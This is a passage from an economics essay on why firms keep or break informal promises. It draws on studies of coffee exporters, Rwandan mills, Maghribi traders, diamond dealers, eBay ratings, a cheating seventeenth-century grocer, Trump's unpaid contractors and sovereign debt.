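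Another possibility is that districts with a lot of roadbuilding attract more competitive bids for some unrelated reason. Gil and Marion tested this by looking at contracts one to two years away, which should have a similar effect if the district is what matters. They found no effect. Firms may not know about projects that far ahead, but the result also suggests that the future business that keeps a subcontractor honest lies mostly within the next year. If so, the first few rents in the self-enforcement condition's sum matter most.

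The evidence is indirect because Gil and Marion saw contractors' bids, not how subcontractors behaved. They also had no records of local government contracts, so some partners who seemed to have no future work together may have had plenty. Local governments spent $2.39 billion on highways in 2002, compared with the state's $2.99 billion.

Macchiavello and Morjaria's review describes two other cases in which the value of the future changed suddenly. Large US airlines pay regional carriers to fly some of their routes, and in bad weather they need these carriers to give up landing slots, which no contract can properly arrange. Gil, Kim and Zanarone (2022), in *Relationships Under Stress*, found that after the 2008 financial crisis, an airline was less likely to keep a regional carrier on a route if their overall relationship had a lower expected value. The other case concerns a suspected cartel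 of Colombian energy firms, whose members would have been keeping promises to each other at everyone else's expense. When the government announced a reform that would make the cartel harder to sustain, some firms' bids collapsed immediately, before the reform took effect. Bernasconi and colleagues (2022) calculated that collusion would satisfy the self-enforcement condition before the reform but not after it.

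### When the gain from cheating jumps

Kenyan exporters know when Valentine's Day is and can agree on a shipment they will still be willing to make then, but coffee exporters can't foresee jumps in the world price. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, Blouin and Macchiavello (2019) studied forward contracts, in which an exporter agrees to deliver coffee at a later date. They had records of 800 contracts involving more than 300 exporters in 21 developing countries. Unlike the Kenyan customs data, these records covered both what the exporters promised and what they delivered.

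Economists call it strategic default when an exporter could have delivered but found it more profitable not to. If he was unable to deliver, the default can be called forced. Only strategic default is evidence that the prospect of future business was too weak to make him deliver. A buyer waiting for coffee may be unable to tell which has happened, and an exporter who has sold his coffee to someone else has good reason to blame the harvest.

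Blouin and Macchiavello separated deliberate defaults from unavoidable ones by comparing two types of contract. Some set a fixed price in advance, while others use the world price on delivery plus an agreed premium. If an exporter has agreed to a fixed price of $2.00 a pound and the world price unexpectedly rises to $2.60, he can gain 60 cents a pound by selling his coffee to somebody else. He would gain nothing by doing this if his price were tied to the world price. A flood or a broken machine would stop him from delivering under either contract.

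The study measured how surprising a price was by comparing the market price on the delivery date with the futures price for that date when the contract was signed. Unexpected price rises led to more defaults on fixed-price contracts but had no such effect on contracts tied to the world price.

The defaults could still have had an innocent explanation. When world prices rise, farmers may want more for their beans, and an exporter with a fixed selling price might be unable to afford them. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at price rises that came after the harvest, when exporters had already paid the farmers and stored the coffee. Defaults on fixed-price contracts rose even then. They estimated that about half of the defaults they observed were strategic. Many of the exporters who defaulted stayed in business in later years, which suggests that they weren't in serious financial trouble.

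In an earlier paper, *Tropical Lending*, Blouin and Macchiavello used the timing of price changes in a similar way to study contracts with 197 coffee washing stations, which process the fruit, in 18 countries. Defaults became more common when prices rose unexpectedly just before a contract fell due, but not when they rose just after, too late for a station to gain by defaulting. Blouin and Macchiavello also found that relationships with lenders and foreign buyers deterred strategic default.

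Default was still fairly rare, and buyers did punish it. They were more likely to drop a supplier who defaulted after a price jump than one who defaulted at other times, so they seem to have had some idea of which suppliers were unwilling to deliver and which were unable. But punishment was far from certain, so s in the previous section's notation was well below 1. One buyer said in an interview that exporters ask to renegotiate when prices go up, and that "the majority of the time we accept it." The buyer added that enforcing the contract was almost impossible, and that refusing to buy the exporter's coffee again was not always a good choice.

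The default rate is a poor guide to the damage done by the temptation to default. A fixed price protects both sides from price swings, but only partners with a valuable relationship can risk one. Newer partners more often tie the price to the world market, which leaves little to gain from cheating but exposes them to price swings. Strategic defaults therefore occur among partners who trust each other relatively well, because those who trust each other least avoid fixed prices. Blouin and Macchiavello estimated, using a model fitted to the data, that the possibility of strategic default reduces output by an average of 15.8 percent.

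### How competition weakens informal agreements

Competition should weaken the incentive to keep a promise because it reduces the rent at stake and gives each side other partners to turn to after a breach. Macchiavello and Morjaria tested this in *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2021), which they summarize in their later review.

Around 2012, Rwanda had about 200 coffee mills, which bought from some 400,000 small farmers. Besides exchanging coffee for cash, mills and farmers traded inputs, services and credit throughout the year, which only works if each side expects the other to pay or deliver later. A farmer who has had help from one mill may be tempted to sell the harvest to another. Macchiavello and Morjaria used surveys of every mill and a random sample of farmers to measure how common these informal arrangements were.

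Investors may build mills where farmers are especially productive or especially hard to deal with, so comparing mills with many and few competitors would not have isolated the effect of competition. Macchiavello and Morjaria instead used an engineering model of where mills ought to go. A mill will probably face more competitors if there are good sites for mills in the ring of land around the area where it buys its coffee. Those sites should not otherwise affect how the mill operates, provided that the researcher also accounts for conditions inside the mill's own area.

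Mills with more competition had fewer informal arrangements with farmers and performed worse. An additional competitor also reduced the total amount of coffee that farmers sold to mills, so the new mill was not just taking business from existing mills. Farmers were worse off too, because they lost more from the breakdown of these arrangements than they gained from having another buyer.

The Rwandan result may not apply everywhere. *Relational Contracts and Trust in a High-Tech Industry* (Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) found that in the German car industry, manufacturers and suppliers with more trust also had more competition among suppliers. In the paper's model, a manufacturer that expects to trade for a long time can let more suppliers compete, so trust allows competition rather than resulting from it. The German finding is only a correlation, while the Rwandan study has a credible way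 to isolate the effect of competition. Still, the German finding suggests that the number of competitors matters less than whether suppliers still have something to lose.

Even a buyer with little competition may have too little future business at stake for sellers to trust its promises. In Kenya's dairy trade, farmers who find it hard to save will accept a much lower price for their milk in return for one large payment later. Casaburi and Macchiavello (2019), in *Demand and Supply of Infrequent Payments as a Commitment Device*, found experimentally that farmers did not trust small, informal traders to make that payment. A trader could collect milk for weeks and then leave without paying, and farmers had no reason to think that the prospect of losing future business would stop him.

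### Why partners may still fail to cooperate

Researchers have to estimate what a relationship is worth in the field, but in a laboratory they can choose the payoffs and the chance that a game continues for another round, which corresponds to δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) surveyed these experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Macchiavello and Morjaria conclude from this research that people are more likely to cooperate when the self-enforcement condition holds, but that they cooperate much less than the theory predicts.

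One reason is that the self-enforcement condition leaves out what the victim of a breach loses. Suppose two partners each earn 20 a period if both are honest and nothing if neither is, while someone who cheats an honest partner gets 50. Cheating then gains an extra 30, and if δ is 0.75, the future loss of 60 is more than enough to deter it. But each partner must choose before knowing what the other will do. If the victim of cheating loses 10, honesty is the better choice as long as the other partner is at least 25 percent likely to be honest, and if the victim loses 90, that threshold rises to 75 percent. The self-enforcement condition is the same in both cases, but two cautious strangers might trade in the first and not in the second.

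New trading partners could reduce the risk of being cheated by starting with small orders, so that neither has much to lose while they learn about each other. Trade between Kenyan rose exporters and their buyers developed in much this way. Partners that had already completed more shipments together traded more roses, even in the week when cheating was most tempting.

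## Does bad news reach, and move, people who were not cheated?

People sometimes refuse to deal with a firm that cheated someone else, but usually only if somebody keeps track of the firm's conduct and the people refusing have their own reasons to avoid it. Kenyan exporters and their main buyers traded so often that each could punish the other without help, but a customer who will place only one order depends on how strangers react if the firm cheats.

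### Punishment by contagion

In Kandori's contagion model, those strangers need to know only whether they have met a cheat. Suppose 100 traders pair off at random every week and can't recognize anyone they have met before. Two honest partners earn 1 each, someone who cheats an honest partner earns 1.5, and two cheats earn nothing. Everyone starts out honest, but anyone who meets a cheat becomes one. After one trader cheats, the number of cheats roughly doubles each week at first. After eight weeks, more than nine traders in ten are cheating, so the first cheat has almost nobody left to exploit. The spread is only a little slower in larger groups, taking about twelve weeks with 1,000 traders.

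The delay still weakens the threat. With the same payoffs, two traders who always dealt with each other would stay honest if δ was at least one-third, because a cheat would lose his only partner the next week. In the group of 100, the threshold is about 0.84 by a rough calculation, because a cheat can exploit honest partners for several weeks before the collapse reaches him.

Victims also have to be willing to retaliate. A trader who has just been cheated could stay honest to slow the collapse of cooperation and preserve some of his own future trade. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, addressed this by adding a random public signal after which everyone sometimes returns to being honest. This shortens the collapse, so the victim has less reason not to retaliate. Ellison also showed that sufficiently patient traders can cooperate without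 the signal, and that this cooperation survives small amounts of noise.

Deals can fail by accident, and a trader who mistakes an accident for cheating starts the same collapse that real cheating would. In *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky found that the best arrangement of the kind they studied punishes a failed deal only some of the time. Even under that arrangement, traders do worse when accidents are more common or cheating is more profitable.

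Contagion is also a poor description of most markets. A driver whose garage overcharges him doesn't go on to cheat his grocer. And a large population will include a few people who cheat whatever the consequences, so if cheating were contagious, any one of them could ruin trade for everybody else.

### A record of who has cheated

Traders can punish only the cheat if they can find out who he is. In another version of Kandori's model, each person carries a label that changes with his conduct. These labels can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone, as long as somebody keeps them accurate.

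In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990), a trader can pay a private judge a small fee before a deal to learn whether his partner has failed to pay an earlier judgment. If the partner then cheats him, he can complain, and the judge awards damages. The judge has no police to make the cheat pay, so he can only record a refusal, which later partners will learn about when they ask.

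Suppose the seller of machine parts from the earlier example takes 100 from a new buyer and ships scrap, and the judge orders her to return the money. She has no legal reason to comply, but if she refuses, she loses the 20 she could earn on each honest order from everyone else who consults the judge. With these numbers, she will return the money as long as her δ from one order to the next is at least about 0.83. Since she would have to return it, she has no reason to cheat. The record gives a buyer who will never return about as much protection as a regular customer has.

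Milgrom and colleagues stress that merchants must be willing to ask about their partners, avoid known violators, provide evidence and pay what the judge awards. Each of these steps takes money or effort. In their model, only traders who asked beforehand can complain afterwards, which gives them a reason to ask. A buyer who doesn't pay the fee for asking has no protection, and a seller who knows this will cheat him. The arrangement therefore needs a low fee, damages that exceed the cost of complaining, and future trade that is worth more than the damages. It also needs a judge who can establish the facts and won't take bribes to leave a name off the record.

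Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the Champagne fairs, which were the center of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some research also casts doubt on whether the medieval "law merchant" ever existed as a legal code. The model's logic doesn't depend on this history, but if Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the fairs are not evidence that merchants can enforce contracts without a state.

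### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

The evidence on the Maghribi traders is richer because their letters survived in a synagogue in Fustat, Egypt. The traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat who sent pepper to Sicily needed an agent there to sell it. He couldn't see what price the agent got, so the agent could report a lower price and keep the difference.

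*Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif 1989) describes a coalition of merchants in which an agent who cheated one member risked losing work from the others. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) explains why it can be in the interest of merchants he never harmed to refuse to hire him. If merchants expect one another to shun known cheats, a known cheat has little future work to lose. He is therefore more likely to cheat again than an agent with a clean record, even if the two are equally honest by nature, so each merchant does better to hire someone else.

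The opposite expectation is also self-fulfilling. If merchants expect only the victim and his close associates to react, a known cheat still has almost as much to lose by cheating again as anyone else would by cheating, so other merchants have no reason to avoid him. Greif argues that this happened in Genoa. Whether strangers act on bad news can thus depend on whether they expect other strangers to act on it.

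Greif's most vivid case is Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abun complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody in those lands would do business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whose dissertation Greif cites, concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network. If so, the community kept punishing him after he had answered the charge. In another case, around 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent, Yahya ben Musa, of keeping the revenue from a sale. Yahya wrote that people had become hostile and that his debtors were withholding payment.

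Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital* (2011). They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the Maghribis used courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements informally, but argue that this web had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders. In their view, medieval European merchants combined reputation and law in much the same way. They read Abun's letter as referring to an accusation in court, and they think the money withheld from Yahya concerned his father's estate, not his conduct as an agent.

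Greif replies that the word in Abun's letter is *majlis*, which can mean any place where people gather, and that Yahya was liable for his late father's debts in any case. Across all the sources his critics cite, he finds at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts. In one of them, a trader waited about ten years before taking action against a partner who had been avoiding him. Edwards and Ogilvie object that papers for Muslim courts were in Arabic script, so people were less likely to deposit them in the synagogue. Greif responds that the synagogue's collection contains many legal documents, some in Arabic script. The documents include 13 cases about the estates of agents who died abroad, which by law had to go to court, and at most six about an agent's conduct.

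But counting lawsuits can't settle the matter. Greif points out that a court may hear few cases because it deters cheating or because it is useless. Boycotts pose the same problem, since merchants rarely need to carry out a threat that works. Edwards and Ogilvie object that this reasoning would let someone claim, without evidence, that any institution existed. Greif responds by comparing the Maghribis with the Genoese. About 15 percent of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns how other traders behaved, while none of the thousands of letters in an archive from sixteenth-century Genoese merchants gives outsiders the details of a deal. The archives are five centuries apart, though Greif maintains that the Genoese didn't share such information earlier either.

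The two sides now disagree less than their language suggests. According to Greif's *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Edwards and Ogilvie argued in 2008 that the legal system was the Maghribis' main way of enforcing contracts, but by 2012 they held that the evidence was too thin to judge its relative importance. Greif says he never denied that the Maghribis used courts, and thinks courts helped reputation work by making misconduct public. Goldberg (2012) also describes traders who used both gossip and legal mechanisms. The letters are good evidence that news of misconduct reached distant merchants and that some of them reacted. They are weaker evidence that this would have kept agents honest without help from courts, and they can't show how many cheats escaped notice.

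### Organized shunning among diamond dealers

Diamond dealers in New York relied less on rumor. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the Diamond Dealers Club, whose members often made large deals by word of mouth and on credit. Diamonds are easy to carry off and hard to trace, and a dealer waiting for payment may be unable to pay his own debts by the time a court rules in his favor.

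Members agreed to bring disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of suing. The club kept a case confidential if the loser paid what he owed, so a dealer who had made an honest mistake could settle without damaging his name. If the loser refused to pay, he risked his access to the whole trade, because the club publicized his default to its own members and to diamond exchanges in other countries, and could suspend or expel him.

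The club thus acted as the judge does in Milgrom and colleagues' model, but it could also deprive a dealer of a place to trade, information about other dealers, and partners willing to extend credit. Many members also belonged to the same religious community, so a disgraced dealer could lose standing among his neighbors. He couldn't easily recover these things by moving to another city, because the exchanges shared information.

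The system still had legal backing, since New York courts would enforce the arbitrators' awards. Bernstein explains why dealers would want such a system and how its rules fit together, but doesn't measure how much more often they would have cheated without it.

### Ratings on eBay

Online ratings make it very easy to warn strangers. After a sale on the auction site eBay, the buyer can rate the seller, and later buyers can see the seller's record before they bid. If the difficulty of spreading news were all that stopped strangers from punishing a dishonest seller, ratings should remove that obstacle.

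*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a field experiment in which an established dealer in vintage postcards sold matched lots, some under his usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more when he used his usual name, the kind of premium that Shapiro's theory predicts. But among the new names, one or two negative ratings had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay.

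*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010), which followed eBay sellers over time, found a much stronger reaction. A seller's weekly sales were typically growing by 5 percent before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8 percent after it. Such a sharp reversal would be hard to explain if strangers had ignored the rating.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment, the same dealer sold similar postcards throughout, so any difference in price had to come from the feedback record. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's data, a seller may have received his first bad rating just as he was becoming careless or losing interest in the business, and his sales might have fallen anyway. The negative ratings in the experiment also belonged to newcomers. Buyers probably didn't expect much of them to begin with, and may learn more from a first bad rating on a long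 record.

A seller's later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. Cabral and Hortaçsu attribute the faster arrival to sellers making less effort once their reputations had suffered. Greif's merchants would have had the same reason to worry about hiring a known cheat. Sellers also received more negative ratings than usual shortly before they left eBay. One would expect this of people with little future business to protect, although a run of bad ratings might also have driven some of them out.

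Ratings can warn strangers only if unhappy buyers leave bad ones. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that eBay sellers averaged 99.3 percent positive ratings, with a median of 100 percent. Buyers weren't nearly that satisfied. Many who had a bad experience left no rating, since writing one takes time and mostly helps other people. Until 2008, a seller could also retaliate by giving the buyer a negative rating.

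Nosko and Tadelis therefore divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, so that sales with no rating lower the score. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. One gets 80 positive ratings and one negative, and the other gets 40 positive ratings and no negative ones. On the usual measure, the share of ratings that are positive, the second seller looks slightly better, with 100 percent against about 99. On Nosko and Tadelis's measure, the first scores 80 percent and the second 40.

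People who bought from sellers who scored low on the new measure were less likely to buy anything on eBay again. When such a buyer leaves, most of the lost business is lost by eBay and its honest sellers, and hardly any by the seller who disappointed him. In an experiment, eBay changed its search results for some buyers to favor sellers with high scores, and those buyers were more likely to come back. eBay could use buyers' silence even though other shoppers never saw it.

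### What separates these settings

In a small group, people can more easily judge the accuser as well as the accused. When Yahya came under attack, the leader of North Africa's Jewish community reassured him that people remembered his opponent's earlier false claims. A stranger reading an online complaint knows nothing about the person who wrote it. Familiarity can also protect someone who deserves the blame. Customers of the grocer Francis Newton didn't believe the gossip about him.

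Outsiders rely less on personal opinion when a complaint turns on a simple fact. An arbitrator can establish whether a dealer paid for a stone, and dealers in other countries can act on the result without knowing either party. An arbitrator would find it much harder to establish that a faraway agent could have got a better price for pepper if he had tried. Greif notes that the Maghribi court cases against agents were all about handing over money, which suggests that merchants left complaints about negligence to reputation, where strangers had to rely on somebody's opinion.

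A record keeper lets the group grow, as eBay's millions of users show, but the record contains only what people choose to report. A diamond dealer who complains to his club may get his money back, and a Maghribi merchant could publicize a dispute to pressure an agent into compensating him, but an eBay buyer who leaves a bad rating usually gets nothing in return. When a broken promise has no particular victim, even fewer people have a reason to report it, and the press has given little attention to companies that missed their climate targets.

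## Why do people keep dealing with those who break their word?

People often keep dealing with a firm that has cheated them, and many have good reasons to. These reasons lower the expected loss in the self-enforcement condition. If victims can't tell a breach from a mistake, they rarely blame the firm, so q is low. If they know what happened but expect to be worse off if they leave, the firm loses little business, so s is low.

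### Small cheats that look like mistakes

Kadens (2019), in *Cheating Pays*, uses the career of Francis Newton, a grocer in early seventeenth-century London, to show that a trader can cheat for years even where reputation ought to restrain him. Newton's customers bought from him repeatedly and could have bought the same goods from other grocers nearby. They met at inns and at the Royal Exchange, so gossip spread easily. Only members of London's trade companies could legally trade in the city, so the Grocers' Company could have ended his career by expelling him.

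Two former apprentices later testified about his methods. He would change the weight chalked on a barrel of currants from 2200 to 2300 and charge for the higher figure. He understated the weight of empty containers by a few pounds, so customers were charged for that much wood as if it were fruit. When he bought starch, he slipped a twelve-pound weight into a bag under the scale to make the starch seem lighter. The official charges covered frauds between 1609 and 1617.

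A country shopkeeper had trouble checking any of this. He might not own a scale big enough for a full barrel, and he had little reason to pay to use a public one if he trusted his grocer. One trader sold Newton's goods for more than he had paid and wondered for years why he made almost nothing on them. Even a customer who knew that a barrel was short could not be sure why, because scales were imperfect and the apprentices who did the weighing made mistakes. So when a customer found 30 pounds missing from a 500-pound cask, he asked for the difference, Newton paid it, and the customer went on trusting him.

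If a refund is the only penalty, cheating never leaves a seller worse off than honesty would. A grocer who shorts ten customers by 30 pounds of currants each and refunds the one who notices still keeps 270 pounds. Newton also seems to have dealt honestly with customers he knew would reweigh their goods, and such customers later testified that he was honest.

Nobody would mistake an undelivered cargo or an unpaid bill for a weighing error. Kadens accepts that fear for their reputations may well stop merchants from cheating that seriously.

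Newton got into trouble only after he made enemies. In 1618 another grocer, John Wall, sued him over a lease, and Newton's former apprentices gave evidence of his cheating. One of them, Griffin Smith, had expected Newton to make him a partner. Smith and his allies went round shops and taverns telling customers that Newton had robbed them. Many customers didn't believe it, partly because the accusers tended to ask for their business in the same conversation. A starchmaker named Aaron Kettle left one such meeting, asked Newton whether the story was true, and accepted his denial.

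In 1622 the Court of Star Chamber found Newton guilty, fined him £1,000 and ordered him to apologize in front of the Grocers' Company. He may never have paid the whole fine. He bought sugar from a merchant the next month, took on new apprentices in 1625, 1627 and 1629, and left his heirs a working business when he died in 1630.

The case is better evidence of how customers respond to gossip than of how they respond to a conviction, because those who described leaving Newton and coming back testified before the verdict. Later records show that he stayed in business, but Kadens acknowledges that we don't know whether people still dealt with him in the same way. One customer did stop dealing with him, and a fellow grocer did less business with him despite believing that Newton had become honest.

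### When a fight costs more than the loss

None of the people Newton allegedly cheated sued him or complained to the Grocers' Company. Wall did fight, for reasons of his own, and it ruined him. He put his expenses at almost £500 and later had to ask the company for charity. Ernst (2023), in *Kadens on Fraud Prevention in Historical Perspective*, reports Kadens's broader conclusion from premodern England that people weigh the cost of preventing fraud against the harm it does and tolerate some fraud.

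Legal costs can make it sensible to accept even an obviously deliberate breach. Parloff (2016), in *Why U.S. Law Makes It Easy for Donald Trump To Stiff Contractors*, gives the example of a supplier who carpets a hotel for $100,000 and isn't paid. In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, and the most the supplier can normally win is the $100,000 he was owed. If his lawyers cost $30,000, he ends up with $70,000. He would therefore do better to accept $75,000 from the owner than to win in court, and the owner would keep $25,000.

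If the supplier has only an 80 percent chance of winning, a lawsuit is worth $50,000 to him on average, so he should accept any settlement above that. In England, where the loser generally pays the winner's legal fees, a supplier who was certain to win quickly would turn down $75,000.

A lawsuit would be expensive for the owner too. If he lost, he would owe the full $100,000 plus his own lawyers' fees, so his threat to fight works only if the supplier believes it. The supplier is more likely to believe an owner who has fought many small claims, just as Selten's chain store might deter competitors by fighting the early ones. A reputation for fighting claims can therefore make it cheaper for a firm to break its promises.

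Parloff thinks few businesspeople exploit the legal rule, because most have a conscience and most need their suppliers again. He describes two situations in which that need does not restrain them. A developer may build in a different city each time and hire local firms he will never use again, or an owner may be about to retire, sell the business or go bankrupt. Parloff calls the practice "selling out one's goodwill."

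Parloff was writing about Donald Trump, whose companies failed to pay many of the contractors on his Atlantic City casinos in full or on time. The firmest evidence comes from records that New Jersey's casino regulator released in 1990. They showed that Trump's companies owed $69.5 million to 253 subcontractors on the Taj Mahal casino, according to *Hundreds allege Donald Trump doesn't pay bills*, a 2016 USA Today investigation. The newspaper also found at least 60 lawsuits and more than 200 liens (claims against a property for unpaid work) from people who said Trump or his companies owed them money. Lawsuits and liens are only claims, however, and Trump and his companies won many of these disputes.

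In one case, a Florida judge found a painter's claim credible and ordered the sale of a Trump golf resort to pay him more than $30,000. A manager for the general contractor had testified that the painter went unpaid because Trump "already paid enough." Trump's lawyers asked the court to delay the sale.

Many of the Taj Mahal contractors settled for less than they had billed. A contractor who has to pay his own workers this month gains little from a lawsuit that might pay him in full years later. According to a 2016 report in the Fulton Sun, Trump offered immediate payment to contractors who would accept less. Marty Rosenberg, whose firm installed glass, represented 100 to 150 contractors in negotiations and told USA Today that he eventually got about 70 cents on the dollar. John Millar had supplied $3.9 million worth of marble and was still waiting for his money. A third contractor recalled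 Millar saying before a meeting that he needed cash and could lose everything. Court documents suggest that Millar got about 30 cents on the dollar over the next year.

It isn't clear how much of this default Trump's companies could have avoided. The Taj Mahal went bankrupt about a year after it opened, so the default may have been partly forced, in Blouin and Macchiavello's terms. Trump denied at the time that he was short of money and said he first had to check whether the contractors were overcharging.

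Lack of cash is a less obvious explanation for an earlier dispute, though the evidence for that dispute is one family's account. Paul Friel told USA Today that his father's cabinet firm finished work on another Trump casino in 1984 but never received the final $83,600. Friel said Trump told his father that the work was inferior, although the general contractor had approved it, and then said the firm could work on other Trump projects. A lawyer advised the family that suing would cost more than it would recover. Friel said they struggled to find other casino work after standing up to Trump, and the firm filed for bankruptcy in 1989.

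Donald and Ivanka Trump told USA Today that their companies withheld money only for poor, late or unfinished work. Donald Trump added that the complaints came from a tiny fraction of his dealings. If Friel's account of the meeting is accurate, poor work would explain his unpaid bill but not the offer of more work.

In the theory, the prospect of future business keeps a firm honest, but an offer like this one can instead discourage the victim from complaining. A contractor who hopes to earn more from the next job than he could recover in court has a reason not to sue. He also has little to gain from warning others. The law professor Yonathan Arbel, in an abstract posted by Public Citizen, calls information about reputation a public good, which anyone can benefit from without helping to supply it.

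Contractors could have protected themselves by charging Trump more. One who expected to collect only 70 cents on the dollar would have to bid about 43 percent more to receive the same amount. If many contractors did this, Trump's companies paid much higher prices because of their reputation, even though people kept working for them. But neither USA Today nor Parloff gives any evidence about later bids, so we can't tell from these accounts whether contractors raised their prices.

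### Lenders who charge more instead of leaving

The cost of a bad record is easier to see when a government borrows, because governments often borrow at published interest rates. Suppose a lender wants to earn an average of 5 percent a year from a country that it expects to default one year in ten, repaying half of what it owes when it does. The lender can do this by charging about 10.5 percent. It then has no reason to refuse the loan, and the country pays for its record through higher interest every time it borrows.

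Historical evidence suggests that governments face penalties for defaulting but can usually borrow again. *Reputation and International Cooperation* (Tomz, 2007) found that investors charged unproven governments higher interest, then lowered the rate as those governments built a record of repayment. *Sovereign Defaults* (Cruces and Trebesch, 2013) found that governments that had imposed larger losses on their creditors later paid higher interest and waited longer before they could borrow again. Reputation may not explain all of that difference, since these governments may also have had weaker economies.

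Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that fear of these consequences can't be what makes small countries repay. A country that borrows after bad harvests and repays after good ones could, once it owes a lot, stop repaying, invest the money it would have paid abroad, and draw on those savings after the next bad harvest. As long as foreigners will still hold its savings and insure it against bad years, it no longer needs the lenders, so the threat of losing them doesn't deter it from defaulting. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to small countries must depend on sanctions that creditors can impose directly.

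Economists who reexamined the argument agreed that a good record with lenders can't support lending by itself, but they rejected the conclusion that lenders need sanctions. A government has many other relationships, and if a default reduces trust in those, it can lose far more than its access to credit. In their model, reputation supports large loans without direct sanctions.

Some defaults may not count as breaches. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988) distinguishes excusable default from repudiation, which is a refusal to pay that the government can't justify. In the paper's model, governments sometimes default excusably but never repudiate their debts, because they would lose more from being distrusted than they would save. If both sides understood from the start that the government would pay less in a very bad year, lenders who lend again afterwards aren't overlooking a broken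 promise.

### Why victims agree to start again

Creditors often settle for less than a country owes. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1989) describe lenders and governments that negotiate partial defaults knowing they may have to renegotiate later. Such a deal can cost lenders very little. If a country owes 100 but its creditors can never collect more than 40, they can reduce the debt to 80 and still collect 40. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that forgiving 10 or 20 percent of a heavily indebted country's debt would have only a minor effect on what it eventually repaid.

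Two trading partners face a similar choice after a breach. In the earlier example, each order for a machine part is worth 30 to the buyer and 20 to the seller. If the seller ships scrap one month and the buyer never orders again, he gives up 30 a month to punish her. She can point this out and suggest they start afresh. But if he always agrees, she can ship scrap whenever she likes, and he would be foolish to pay her in advance.

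Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the two sides would never both gain by moving to a different stage of it, for example by acting as if a breach had never happened. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied which agreements pass this test. An agreement to stop trading for good after a breach fails, because both sides would rather go back to trading.

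A punishment can be credible if it benefits the victim. The buyer could refuse to place another paid order until the seller sends him a sound part for free. He wouldn't want to waive this condition, because a free part is worth 130 to him and an ordinary order only 30. The seller would rather send the part than lose him, because it costs her 80 once and lets her go back to earning 20 a month.

This is enough to deter her if he always notices a bad part. Cheating gains her 80 this month, but next month she has to spend 80 on the free part and go without her usual 20. If she discounts by a factor of 0.99 a month, that loss of 100 is worth 99 to her today.

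Demanding one free part works much less well for faults that the buyer often misses. The supplier will then cheat unless she expects him to catch her at least 81 percent of the time. If he could convince her that he would leave for good, she would risk losing future profits worth 1,980, and a chance of just over 4 percent of being caught would be enough to deter her. He can demand several free parts instead of one, but not so many that she would rather lose his business. Newton's customers asked for even less than one free part, since they wanted only the goods he had failed to deliver.

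### When nobody else is better

Joyce Dancy, a starch maker, had proof that Newton had cheated her. After a rival grocer's employee warned her, she had her barrels weighed at another shop on the way to Newton's, and Newton's figure was eight pounds lower. Two grocers confronted him on her behalf, and he paid her £8. She later sold him starch again because he still offered the best price.

Dancy's decision may have been sensible. A customer who pays for 500 pounds of currants and receives 470 still gets a better deal than he would elsewhere if the cheat's price is more than 6 percent below everyone else's. A cheat who has been caught also knows that this customer checks. But when Rachel Duffield, another starchmaker, caught Newton tampering with his scale, she took her business to somebody else.

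Leaving a dishonest trader helps only if the alternative is more honest. A sugar merchant testified that many grocers cheated him a little on the weight of his chests, and he didn't think it worth complaining about. Some customers left Newton for Griffin Smith, the apprentice who had denounced him, but Smith treated them badly and they left Smith too.

Switching costs, the costs of moving from one supplier to another, can keep people dealing with a cheat. Kadens cites research by Karen Clay on merchants in nineteenth-century Mexican California, who did not punish cheats when replacing them would have been hard. She also cites a study of sixteenth-century Genoese merchants, who felt that relationships even with cheats were "too valuable to be thrown away completely." A victim may also depend on the cheat for money. In 1582 a man told the Star Chamber that he would not name the person who had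 passed him forged bills, because exposure would ruin the forger, who would then never repay what he owed him.

If a customer would have to spend 50 to find and test a new supplier, she won't leave over breaches she expects to cost her 40. A supplier that knows this can take nearly 50 from her without losing her business. If it has no competitors, it can take more, because her only alternative is to do without the product.

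Market power has two opposite effects on a firm's incentive to keep its word. It raises the rent that the firm would lose if customers left, which Klein and Leffler thought would keep it honest, but it also makes it harder for customers to leave. A federal agency with only one qualified contractor may have this difficulty, as may a company that has built its products around one AI developer's model.

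### A profession where everyone has a record

We can learn little about how often cheats survive from the famous ones who did. Kadens chose Newton's case because its documents ran to more than 500 pages when typed out. If a grocer's customers had quietly left him in 1612, historians would probably have no record of it. Reporters went through Trump's unpaid bills because he was running for president, and he would have been less likely to run if contractors had driven him out of business in the 1980s. Colette Nelson of the American Subcontractors Association told USA Today that developers with a history of not paying contractors are a very small minority. Cheats who were never caught are also missing, so the evidence is biased in both directions.

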